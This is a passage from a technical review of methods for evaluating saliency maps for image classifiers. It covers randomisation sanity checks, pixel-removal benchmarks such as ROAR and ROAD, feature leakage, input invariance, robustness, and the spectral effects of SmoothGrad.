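A network that has learned nothing can also produce outlines when the map isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that reach it through active ReLUs. In a uniform region all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some ReLUs switch on or off, which changes the sum and makes the edge appear in the map. The output of an ordinary edge detector was also strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

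### Shuffling the labels

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the network's design but scrambled the training labels. They trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until the networks reproduced more than 95 percent of the random labels. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They explain the purpose of the test with CT scans. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

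The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a properly trained network. This is a serious practical problem because someone using a map normally has only that one and can't compare it with a map from a network trained on random labels.

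### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made the stronger claim that the maps of random and trained networks were both visually and quantitatively similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a short comment that the quantitative similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

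The first choice was to include black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels automatically. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and independent, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

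$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 for $p=0.5$ and 0.98 for $p=0.8$, although the maps share only their zeros. Sundararajan and Taly found a similar value in a simulation, where the correlation was above 0.8 when half the pixels were zero in both maps.

Leaving out the black pixels reduced the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps to about 0.4, averaged over 50 digits. The remaining correlation could also be explained. Multiplying one digit by two different random vectors gives products whose absolute values have a correlation of 0.424, because bright pixels tend to get larger scores in both.

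The second choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly said they had not shown that the maps were trustworthy, only that the experiment didn't show they were untrustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, so a careless display can lose information that the scores contain.

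*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, reports results both with and without the scores' signs, and by then little factual disagreement remained. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the learned weights, but a display that shows only the scores' absolute values can hide this almost completely.

### What a pass proves

A method can pass these tests without explaining anything. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with all of a network's weights and overlay the resulting noise on the image. Changing a single weight would change the whole map, so the program would get an excellent score on both tests.

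Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a general version of this point for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, part of the index is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the fraction is small. A noisy method therefore looks very sensitive to the weights, and the index can't separate the effect of the randomisation from noise that was there already. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so part of their good result may have come from this.

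Their second objection concerns the randomisation, which starts at the top and so leaves the lower layers as trained for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the change. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. Networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, can change even less. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, and found that the 1,000 logits were still strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should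 hardly have changed.

These arguments apply only while part of the network still has its learned weights, so they don't justify guided backpropagation's map looking the same after the cascade has randomized every layer.

Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The prediction fell further when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several forms of LRP than when they were chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This reverses the order from the randomisation test. It is only moderate evidence for guided backpropagation, because blurring mainly destroys edges and texture, which guided backpropagation highlights regardless of what the network has learned. The result for LRP also comes from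 a group that included several of its inventors. They concede that the blurred images are partly implausible and that a different replacement would give different numbers. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights have any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in these experiments. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map might too, because even random filters respond to strokes and not to empty background. The two maps could therefore be similar even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images it is tested on.

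To separate the two influences, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should not cover everything visible. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, with 99 percent accuracy. A third task put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups of classes. Accuracy on this task was about 77 percent. In the examples they show for the last two tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label and differed clearly from the maps of a random network.

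So guided backpropagation can respond to training. This fits the argument by Nie and colleagues that trained lower layers filter out parts of the image. But the result doesn't show that the map depends on the later layers or on the class being explained, because training on the new task could change all the layers together. Yona and Greenfeld don't recommend guided backpropagation. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

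The 2019 paper *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* illustrates the same weakness. It changes gradient times input by making the classes compete for each pixel and setting the score to zero where the chosen class loses. The modified method passes the checks. In a random network, the winner at each pixel is largely a matter of chance, so the zeros break up the outline that survived without them. The change may well improve the map, but passing the checks isn't enough to establish that.

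Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version reduces the effect of noise through repeated sampling. Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and, instead of using a similarity measure, measures how much more complex the map becomes, assuming that a network without learned structure should give a more disordered map. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original. A later, longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), keeps the principle that a map should respond to the weights, but criticises the original test's similarity measures and the order in which it randomises the layers. Even with these repairs, passing the test is not evidence that the highlighted pixels are the right ones.

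The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) rightly calls passing the test a necessary condition. In its example, SmoothGrad passes, although the map ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Researchers sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a new image classifier and finds low similarity between the maps before and after. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the regions depend on the weights.

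### Changing the class

If a map explains why the network classified an image as "gazelle", the same network's map for another class should often be different. Nielsen and colleagues tested this with seven methods on a single photograph. They kept the network fixed and computed the rank correlation between the map for the true class and the maps for other classes. The maps stayed correlated for every method except Grad-CAM. *There and Back Again* (2020) cites earlier work that found something similar for the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation.

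For the plain gradient, this seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, whose gradient map of a cat changed greatly when they switched to a random class. Both results come from very few images, and two properties of the scores could make gradient maps look alike across classes even when the method is working correctly.

The loss of signs is again one reason maps for different classes can look the same. With only two classes, gazelle and impala, anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the two gradients are exact opposites. Taking absolute values makes the two maps identical. This result is correct, because evidence for one animal is evidence against the other.

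The other is a component that can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. If it is large, it dominates the gradient of every logit, and the maps for all classes look alike. Subtracting one logit from another cancels this component. For plain gradients, a user who wants to know why the network preferred one class over another should therefore map the difference between the two logits, because a map of one logit alone is unreliable for this purpose.

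Neither excuse applies to guided backpropagation, whose backward rule loses most of the information that distinguishes the classes. Grad-CAM does much better because it weights the grids from the last convolutional layer according to the class and doesn't send the signal back through the earlier layers.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the network, but they don't check whether it highlights the pixels that matter to the prediction. The obvious way to check is to remove pixels and see how the class score changes. Researchers usually start with either the pixels the map scores highest or those it scores lowest. If the map is good, the class score should fall quickly in the first case and stay high for a long time in the second.

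Every pixel in an image must have a value, so a removed pixel needs a replacement, and the choice of replacement can change which pixel's removal lowers the score most. For example, a model might compute the linear score $3x_1+x_2$ for an image with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$. The table shows how far the score falls when black or mid-grey replaces one pixel.

| Pixel replaced | With black (0) | With mid-grey (0.5) |
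|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing pixels with black favours a map that ranks the first pixel higher, while replacing them with grey favours the opposite ranking. A method has an advantage if it uses the same baseline as the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that the choice of baseline strongly affects how methods rank in such tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements to reduce this problem. Averaging makes it harder for a method to win through a lucky choice of baseline, but it can hide that different replacements favour different methods.

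The damaged images are also unfamiliar to the network, which was Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to such tests. A black patch, for example, adds sharp edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020), which Nielsen and colleagues discuss, used methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, to check whether pixel-removal tests rank explanation methods in the same order on different images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rankings mostly disagreed. The results varied widely from image to image and changed when the removed pixels were filled with random values instead of the dataset mean. Results from removing the highest-scoring pixels first also correlated poorly with results from removing the lowest-scoring pixels first.

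The variation in the methods' ranking between images matters most for trust. A doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether the map is right for that scan. A benchmark can show which method is best on average over thousands of images, but that average is of little help if the ranking changes from image to image. The study used only one dataset, so the amount of variation may differ on others.

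#### Retraining on the damaged images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hooker and colleagues (2018), addresses the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every image with one method, replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels in the training and test sets with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered training set. Because the new network has already seen images altered this way, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. They trained five networks for every combination of method and share of pixels removed, to average out chance differences between training runs.

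The idea was tested on artificial data in which the informative variables were known. When the useless variables were removed first, following a deliberately bad ranking, accuracy after retraining stayed high until 75 percent of the variables were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

A method's ranking of pixels must be compared with a random ranking. On ImageNet, a network retrained on images with 90 percent of the pixels removed at random still reached about 64 percent accuracy, compared with about 77 percent on intact images. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, and a network can learn to use the few that remain. If a method has found the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than random removal does. This did not happen with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or ordinary SmoothGrad, although SmoothGrad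 produces cleaner pictures. Among the methods tested, only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly lowered accuracy more than random removal, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation determined which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70 percent were gone. Grad-CAM and several methods that learn which parts of the image to keep did much better.

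These poor results are hard to interpret because retraining replaces the network whose prediction the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises gazelles only by their horns, and a faithful map highlights the horns in every photograph. Once the horns are removed, the retrained network can learn to use the stripe on the flank instead and reach the same accuracy. ROAR would then count the faithful map as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several variables are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels add to the rest of the image, rather than how much the original network relied on them.

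The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map traces a handwritten 7 exactly and the test paints those pixels grey, a grey 7 remains, and the retrained network can recognise it. The more precisely the map follows the object, the more the removed region reveals. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak and found that it strongly affects the results. They proposed Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the shape of the region harder to detect. The images also look natural enough to test the original network without retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 percent. With the leak reduced, different versions of the removal test ranked the methods more consistently.

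ROAD is an improvement because it tests the network that the user cares about. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. The likely reason is that with a blurry map the test removes whole regions, while with a fine-grained map it removes scattered pixels that their neighbours can replace. The 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, since smoothing the map of one fine-grained method raised its result to the level of Grad-CAM. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network, so the improvement can't mean that the map has become more faithful. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also come from the smoothness of its maps.

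#### Current benchmarks

Removal tests remain standard, although researchers now tend to use several at once. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, reports both ROAD curves and faithfulness correlation on ImageNet. To compute faithfulness correlation, researchers repeatedly replace a random set of pixels with baseline values, then correlate the sets' average scores with the changes in the logit. The result still depends on the baseline, though not on a single order of removal.

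Sarpong and Commey point out that measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. Some measure how much the output falls when the top features are removed, and others how much it falls when only those features remain. Another checks completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by construction, so passing that check gives no new information about the network.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a damaged image may get the same class score as the original even though the network computes it through different internal steps, a problem that changing the fill-in colour can't fix. The paper therefore compares hidden-layer activity on the two images. If the activity differs, a good result in a removal test may reflect how the network handles damaged images rather than how it reached the original prediction.

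### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests give only indirect evidence of which pixels mattered. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the common assumption that pixels with large gradients are the ones that help to distinguish the classes. It uses both a modified version of ROAR and a dataset in which the distinguishing pixels are known.

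Their measure, DiffROAR, makes two sets of damaged images. One keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients, the other an equal number with the smallest. A new network learns from each set, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR} = \text{accuracy(top pixels kept)} - \text{accuracy(bottom pixels kept)}$$

A positive score supports the assumption, a score near zero means the gradients rank pixels no better than chance, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients are more useful. The subtraction cancels some of the damage common to both sets. It can't remove the leak through the mask, because the two masks have different shapes.

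Shah and colleagues ran this test on four image datasets. Scores were often near zero or negative for ordinary networks, but they were positive for adversarially trained networks. Robust training thus had a large effect on whether the gradients pointed to useful pixels, and the comparison didn't rely on anyone's impression of the maps.

The second experiment used BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. Their order varies at random. A network that classifies these images well must be using the digit, so a map that highlights the fixed pattern marks a region irrelevant to the image's class.

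The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the decisive feature appears in other images. When they tested this by putting the digit in the top block of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task for a network with one hidden layer.

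A small example shows how a perfect classifier can behave like this. Suppose an image has ten positions. One of them, chosen at random, contains +1 for the first class or −1 for the second, and the other nine contain 0. Adding up the ten values always gives the right class. The gradient of the sum is 1 at every position, so the map gives each empty position as much weight as the one with the signal. The map is correct about sensitivity, because putting a value in an empty position would change the output, but it doesn't show where the evidence was in this image. Gradient times input would show this, since it multiplies the gradient at the nine empty positions by zero.

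The sum is also easy to attack. Lowering every value by slightly more than 0.1 turns a total of +1 negative. A more robust classifier could ignore values between −0.4 and 0.4 and count only how far a value lies beyond that range. It would withstand changes of up to 0.42 at every position, and its gradient would be 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. In this example, ignoring small values both protects the classifier against small changes in the empty positions and prevents leakage in its map. BlockMNIST shows that robust training can remove leakage, but it does not show how much remains in ordinary use, because natural photographs do not divide so neatly into signal and empty space.

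#### Planted defects

People who use a map to check a classifier are usually looking for faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo and colleagues, deliberately introduces faults and checks whether the maps reveal them. The faults include a background that always appears with the same class, wrong labels in the training data, partly randomised weights, and test images of a kind the network was not trained to recognise.

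When the network relied on the background, the maps highlighted it. But they didn't reliably identify mislabeled training images, and methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, failed to reveal random weights in the upper layers. Even a map that contained the relevant clue didn't necessarily help people spot a defective model, since participants in an accompanying user study relied mainly on the network's predictions.

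Explanations revealed the planted backgrounds to researchers who already knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added signals such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then measured how well an explanation would expose the signal to someone who didn't know what it was.

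The methods were ineffective under these conditions, especially for the blur. A tag is a visible object that a map can highlight, but blur covers the whole background, and highlighting the background doesn't show the user whether its colour, content or sharpness mattered. Some maps also indicated that a network depended on the planted signal when it did not, which could lead a user to reject a sound classifier.

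## How maps change with noise, shifts and settings

A good map changes when someone scrambles the network behind it. But many maps also change considerably when someone stores the same pixels in a different number range, adds faint noise to a photograph, or reruns a method with a different random seed. These changes hardly affect the prediction and aren't attempts to mislead, and there is no obvious reason for them to alter the map.

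### A shift that the network cancels

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues shift the input by a constant and adjust the network's bias so that the output stays the same. For example, a network with one input, a weight of 3 and no bias outputs 3 at $x=1$. If we add 2 to every input and lower the bias by 6 to compensate, the input becomes 3 and the output is still $3\cdot3-6=3$. The gradient is also still 3, but gradient times input rises from 3 to 9.

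The same trick works on images. Add a fixed pattern $m$ to every image, and lower the bias of each first-layer neuron by $w^\top m$:

$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m = w^\top x+b$$

Every neuron then receives the same value as before, so all predictions and gradients stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

They tested this on MNIST with a fully connected network, storing the digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. The maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed, but those from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline didn't. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of the method it was averaging did.

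A black baseline doesn't help against every pattern. When the researchers added a checkerboard to all the images, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps, because a uniformly black image doesn't contain it. They could also choose what the map would show. Under gradient times input, the shift that gives a pixel a desired score is that score divided by the gradient, minus the original pixel value. In the one-weight network, where the gradient is 3 and the original input is 1, a score of 30 requires a shift of 9. The researchers used this method to compute a pattern that made the explanation of a handwritten digit show a drawing of a cat.

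In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) objects that the comparison of baselines was unfair. The black baseline moved with the images because it was always set to their darkest value, while the zero baseline stayed at 0. Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images and recovered the original map. The one-weight network shows why. With the baseline still at 0, Integrated Gradients gives $3\cdot(3-0)=9$. The output at 0 is now −6, so 9 is the correct difference between it and the output at 3. With the baseline moved to 2, the method gives $3\cdot(3-2)=3$, as before the shift.

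Tan also reports that moving the baseline failed to restore the map when the shift was a cross-shaped pattern. This seems to conflict with the algebra. If the biases cancel the pattern exactly, the gradients along the line from baseline to image stay the same after the move, and so do the distances between the two, so Integrated Gradients must give the same map for any pattern. Perhaps the biases didn't cancel the cross exactly. A convolutional layer, for example, has only one bias per filter, so it can't cancel a pattern that varies across the image.

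The objection therefore answers most of the case against Integrated Gradients, including the checkerboard and cat examples, if the user knows about the shift and moves the baseline to match. It does not defend gradient times input, which has no baseline to move. A "zero" baseline is also still ambiguous, because many image pipelines subtract an average colour from the picture before passing it to the network.

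Tan suggests using the image for which the classifier's probabilities are closest to equal as the baseline. This baseline adjusts automatically to any shift. On small artificial tabular datasets where Tan knew which features mattered, Integrated Gradients was most accurate with baselines near the point of equal probabilities. But a classifier may be equally unsure about many images, so this definition doesn't always give a single baseline.

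### Small changes to the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. For an image $x$ with map $\phi(x)$, they look for the nearby image $x'$ that changes the map most, relative to the size of the step:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

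They only compare close neighbours, since the explanations of two very different images need not be similar. A plain gradient can do very badly on this measure because the derivative jumps when a ReLU switches on. If the derivative is 0 at −0.001 and 1 at 0.001, the ratio of the change in derivative to the distance between the points is 500, and it grows without limit as the two points approach the switch from opposite sides.

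One study compared seven methods on 100 MNIST digits. Five use gradients, relevance scores or occlusion (covering up parts of the image), and the other two were LIME and SHAP. For each digit, a search procedure calculated up to 200 maps, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP, to find the worst-case nearby image. Small changes to the image affected the maps from every method, and LIME's most of all. On an example digit, even ordinary random noise changed the maps a lot, especially those from LIME and occlusion, while the class probability barely moved.

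On ImageNet, the search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs. For one of them, a ResNet gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. The original and changed versions look the same to a person, but their plain gradient maps are very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that gradient methods are steadier than methods that perturb the input, such as LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP had a smaller search budget, and so less chance of revealing their worst cases, which if anything makes the finding stronger. However, two features of the measure, $\hat L$, weaken the finding. Multiplying every score in a map by ten leaves the picture the same but makes $\hat L$ ten times larger, so a fair comparison needs scores on a common scale. LIME also draws random samples and can give two different maps for the same image. Because $\hat L$ divides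 the difference between maps by the size of the change to the input, a tiny change can make this randomness look like extreme sensitivity to the image.

Whether users should want a stable map may also depend on what they need it for. Suppose a classifier relies partly on the animal and partly on specks in the background, and the specks that matter differ from photograph to photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a map for debugging should probably include the specks, while a map for learning about animals should leave them out. Someone deciding whether to trust the classifier has needs closer to those of someone debugging it. For that person, an unstable map may accurately describe an unstable classifier, and a method that hides the instability removes a warning about the classifier.

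### Settings that the user chooses

Many methods have settings with no obviously right value. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied seven methods using 1,735 ImageNet photographs, two ordinary networks and adversarially trained versions of both. The plain gradient and gradient times input have no settings. The most detailed tests covered SmoothGrad and three methods that alter the image: a sliding grey patch, LIME, and Meaningful Perturbation, which learns the smallest blur that destroys the prediction.

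Some settings, such as the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad and the random seed in LIME, affect only random error. With 800 copies instead of 50, SmoothGrad should have about a quarter of the sampling error, and it still estimates the same average. The maps look almost the same over this range, as Smilkov and colleagues had found, but Bansal and colleagues still measured differences between the pixel scores for ordinary networks. A user can shrink the differences from either setting by taking more samples.

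More computing doesn't remove the effect of settings that change what the method measures. Bansal and colleagues show this with a picture of a tennis ball on a black background. The sliding-patch method covers one part of the picture after another and records how far the class probability falls. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave an empty map, because covering so little of the ball barely affected the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a map that marked an area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance.

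LIME groups similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels and removes random combinations of these superpixels. One way to score its maps is to add the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and measure how quickly the class probability rises. Changing the number of superpixels made this score vary about 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. SmoothGrad was highly sensitive to its noise level. Meaningful Perturbation depended on blur strength and on when the user stopped the optimisation.

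Maps of the adversarially trained networks were mostly steadier for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, but not consistently for LIME or the sliding patch.

Average scores over a dataset hide much of this variation. For ordinary networks, a map's accuracy in locating the object in a single image varied by about half its mean value across the tested settings. Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps looking almost identical but shifted the location score by about 10 percent.

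### Whether the grain is noise

Plain gradient maps are speckled, and many papers, including the tutorial by Nielsen and colleagues, call the speckle noise. But it is the exact derivative of the class score, not random variation, so computing the gradient again for the same network and image gives the same speckle. Whether the speckle matters to the prediction is open to debate.

A score with two pixels makes the problem concrete:

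$$S(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.002\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

The second pixel cannot add or subtract more than 0.002. But the gradient at $x=(0,0)$ is (1, 2), so the second pixel ranks higher in the map. Differentiating multiplies the ripple's height by its frequency, here 1000, as it does with the ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to the loss.

SmoothGrad does the reverse. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. For the same classifier and image, $\sigma=0.001$ lowers the second pixel's score from 2 to 1.21, which still ranks it first, while $\sigma=0.002$ lowers it to 0.27, which puts the first pixel ahead.

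Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this in the language of signal processing. The gradient boosts high frequencies and the noise damps them, so the combination works like a radio tuner that lets one band through. For SmoothGrad, each ripple enters the map with the weight

$$\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

which is largest at $\omega=1/\sigma$. Doubling the noise therefore halves the frequency that the map shows most strongly. A user who tries several noise levels until the map looks right is choosing which part of the classifier's behaviour to see. They suggest choosing the level by how well it matches the classifier's own frequencies, or combining maps from several levels.

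Their formal proof that a map can contradict itself concerns SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients. The tuner comparison fits this variant less well because squares can't cancel. In the two-pixel example, strong noise therefore leaves the second pixel with an average of 2 and the first with 1. Rankings can still flip as the noise level changes, but not because averaging has removed the ripple. In their ResNet-50 examples, SmoothGrad-Squared maps change visibly as the noise increases.

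#### Where the high frequencies come from

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the graininess of gradient maps to the network's design. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so the slope of a network with many ReLUs can change abruptly, which means its class score contains strong high-frequency components.

These frequencies describe how the network's score varies as pixel values change, whereas the grain in a map reflects spatial frequency, which is how quickly the map's scores vary from one pixel to the next. The two are linked because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. If brightness rises gradually across a gazelle's flank, moving along the flank is much like turning up the brightness of one pixel. A network that reacts abruptly to brightness will then produce a map whose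 scores jump between neighbouring pixels. Their theorem is that, for data of this kind, stronger high frequencies in the network go with stronger high spatial frequencies in its gradient. The proof uses approximations, including results for idealised, very wide networks, so much of the support for the claim has to come from the experiments.

They measure grain by the *expected frequency* of a map $e$:

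$$\mathrm{EF}(e)=\int \omega\,S_e(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, averaged over all directions in the image. The result is an average frequency, which is low for a map of broad blobs and high for one in which neighbouring scores alternate.

To test the link, they replaced ReLU with a rounded version called SoftPlus:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

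At $x=0$, where ReLU gives 0, SoftPlus gives 0.77 for $\beta=0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta=10$. As $\beta$ grows, SoftPlus bends more sharply and approaches ReLU. Convolutional networks with different values of $\beta$ were trained on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, and the training was repeated with ten random starts. On average, the expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on every dataset. Because the network designs differed only in $\beta$, this is good evidence that sharp corners in the activation function cause part of the grain.

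Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also increased the high frequencies considerably, while adding layers had little effect. In a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, the ReLU version had a slightly *lower* expected frequency than a version with a smooth activation function (0.239 against 0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory works best for the plain convolutional networks it was developed for.

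### What smoothing costs

Averaging the gradients of noisy copies gives exactly the gradient of another function, namely the average score over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed stand-in for the classifier, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call a surrogate. They define the *explanation gap* between a classifier $f$ and its surrogate $g$ as the squared distance between their gradients, added up over the data:

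$$\text{gap}(f,g)=\int_{\mathcal X}\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla g(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

where $\mathcal X$ stands for the training data. The plain gradient uses no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition. Most methods never write down their surrogate, which makes the integral hard to compute. As a substitute, Mehrpanah and colleagues take the difference between the expected frequency of the plain gradient and that of the method's map. The table gives both quantities, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. The first two networks are small ones trained on Imagenette, and the third is a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

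| Method | ReLU network: frequency | Gap | SoftPlus network: frequency | Gap | ResNet-50: frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.031 |
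| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.133 | 0.130 |

Replacing the ReLUs with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, nearly halved the plain gradient's expected frequency. On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter, creating a gap from the plain gradient. It had little effect on the SoftPlus network, where the gradient was already smoother. Guided backpropagation had no gap on the SoftPlus network, as expected, because its special rule applies only at ReLUs. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's gap was small, while Grad-CAM's was by far the largest, at about half the plain gradient's expected frequency.

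The substitute is a poor measure of faithfulness, however. Flipping a map from left to right puts every score in the wrong place but leaves the expected frequency unchanged, so the gap is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage of working with frequencies, but a saliency map is meant to show which pixels matter, and that depends on where the scores are. A large gap shows that a method has changed the texture of the gradient, but a small one, like that of Integrated Gradients, doesn't show that the map and the gradient highlight the same pixels.

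The smoother SoftPlus networks learned more slowly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training every network once it reached a fixed accuracy on held-out images, 60 percent for Imagenette and 70 percent for CIFAR-10. These accuracies are low, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in networks good enough to use. When they let the networks train for about 200 epochs, the smoother ones ended up less accurate, and the link between $\beta$ and grain was still visible but less clear. A cleaner map of a SoftPlus network also explains only that network, so it doesn't help someone who already has a trained ReLU network and needs to understand its predictions.

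### The case for SmoothGrad

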